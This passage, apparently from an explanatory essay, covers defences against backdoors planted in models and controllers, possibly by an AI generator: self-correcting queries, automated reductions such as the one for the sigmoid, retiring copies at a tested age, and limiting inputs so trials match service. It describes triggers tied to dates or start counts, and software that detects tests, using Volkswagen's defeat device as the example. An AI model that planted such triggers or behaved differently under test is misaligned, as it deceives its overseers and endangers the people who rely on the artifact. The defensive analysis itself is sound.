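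For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of n^O(d), and Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of this order is unavoidable if the defender wants the true value at x. In one of their examples, two functions are almost identical except near the centre of a ball. With 400 inputs and degree 4, they differ by more than 1/400 at fewer than 1 in 20,000 points, but by 1 at the centre. A model can therefore be accurate almost everywhere and still provide very little information about the correct value at one chosen point.

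They also cover a class of functions of yes/no inputs that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. For these, the defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then builds a new model by estimating the weight of each pattern from fresh data. Because the weights don't come from the suspect model, a hidden failure doesn't carry over.

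Averaging a model's answers to inputs near a given input is a common defense against small manipulations, but it doesn't stop a backdoor, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all of those inputs. For example, if a controller fails whenever a tank is between 62% and 63% full, averaging its outputs at 62.4% and 62.6% doesn't help, because both are wrong.

All these methods require the defender to know how the inputs are distributed, and the main results assume that the distribution is uniform. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader classes of suitable functions are common in real data. The methods apply to models of simple relationships but not yet to large language models.

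### Which functions allow it

Finding a reduction for a new function used to require an expert. Erata and colleagues automated the search and tested it on 80 scientific and machine-learning functions. Their software found reductions for 43 of them when it used linear regression and a fixed set of related points to query. It found 64 when language-model agents also proposed points. One is the first known reduction for the sigmoid σ, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks:

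σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

The 80% success rate comes from a benchmark of standard mathematical functions, drawn from research on self-testing programs and on equations that functions satisfy, so it doesn't mean that most programs have a reduction. A reduction for one sigmoid doesn't provide a reduction for a neural network, which may contain thousands of sigmoids. The sigmoid also takes real numbers, so x + r may not hide x as well as it does in modular arithmetic.

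Designers can sometimes build the disguise into the hardware, even when the function has no reduction. One way is multiparty computation, where several circuits compute together without any of them learning the whole input. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) shows that testing can provide concrete guarantees for designs that scramble their inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues note that such defenses require much more complex circuits, plus a simpler master circuit that the user must trust.

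These designs protect a trusted specification from an untrusted manufacturer. If an AI system wrote the specification and hid a failure in it, the scrambled circuits would reproduce that failure.

### Retiring the artifact at a tested age

If engineers can't reset an artifact, they may be able to replace it before it gets older than the copy they tested. Suppose they run one controller through 10,000 consecutive starts and then limit every copy in service to 10,000 starts. A failure set for the 5,000th start would appear in the trial, and one set for the 15,000th would never happen. The argument that no finite monitoring window is long enough doesn't apply, because each controller is retired by the time the window closes.

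At 10,000 starts a year, the utility would replace each controller annually. Replacing software only means clearing the memory and reinstalling the approved file. *Bomberman* points out that nobody can patch a chip, so the utility would have to buy a new one. The replacement must be another copy of the design that passed the trial, since a new design needs its own trial. The cut-off should also come from the engineers' own timer, not from code the generator wrote.

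The utility can extend the limit by running a test copy through more starts than the pumps in service. If the test copy goes through 30,000 starts in a year and each pump in service goes through 10,000, the engineers can allow two more years of service after the first year.

Replacement doesn't help against a trigger set to a calendar date, because old and new copies reach the date together. If the controller must have the date, the engineers can move the clock forward on the rig. A 20-year service life contains 7,305 dates, so they could try a start on each one. Trying every hour would take about 175,000 starts, and each further condition that the generator might combine with the date multiplies that number.

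To justify a one-year course of a drug, a trial would have to follow patients well beyond the end of the course, because harm can appear after they stop taking the drug. Large software is hard to retire because other systems come to depend on it and its data. A plan that people carry out once has no tested copy whose age can be compared with its own. The closest substitute is to approve the plan one stage at a time, but this doesn't protect against a stage with irreversible effects.

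### The same information in trial and use

A controller with no clock and no memory may still distinguish the rig from a real station by the echo in the pipe. The engineers can prevent this by putting their own box between the gauges and the controller, both on the rig and at the station. The box passes on only the tank level, the pressure in the main and the capped time since the last start, each rounded to one of 20 levels. The controller receives these three numbers before the pump moves, returns a complete schedule of speeds for the start, and loses power until the next start. Because it gets no readings while the pump is starting, it never detects the echo.

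The controller then has only 8,000 possible inputs, so the engineers can try them all and check each schedule against what the pipes can withstand. If the controller has no source of randomness, these trials cover everything it can ever do, and the utility could give the generator the full list in advance.

Such a controller also performs worse. It can't distinguish a tank that is 62% full from one that is 64% full, so it must start the pump gently enough for both. It can't respond to a surge that begins while the pump is starting either, so the utility needs a separate pressure limiter. If the engineers allowed one pressure reading a second for 30 seconds, also at 20 levels, there would be about 10^39 possible sequences. Many could never occur in a real pipe, but the rest would still be far too many to test.

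When testers can't try every input, giving the artifact the same information in trials as in service still helps if they also draw inputs with the same frequencies as in service. A trigger then appears as often in trials as in service, and the calculations for random tests apply.

Testers can come close to this for a drug by enrolling the kinds of patients who will later take it. It is much harder for an emergency plan or for an AI agent that needs live data.

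Some readings are also easier to withhold than others. Volkswagen's later software could check the steering wheel only because the engine computer received its angle, and a regulator could perhaps have required carmakers to withhold it. But the software recognised the official tests using curves based on distance and time, which the computer could work out from the car's speed.
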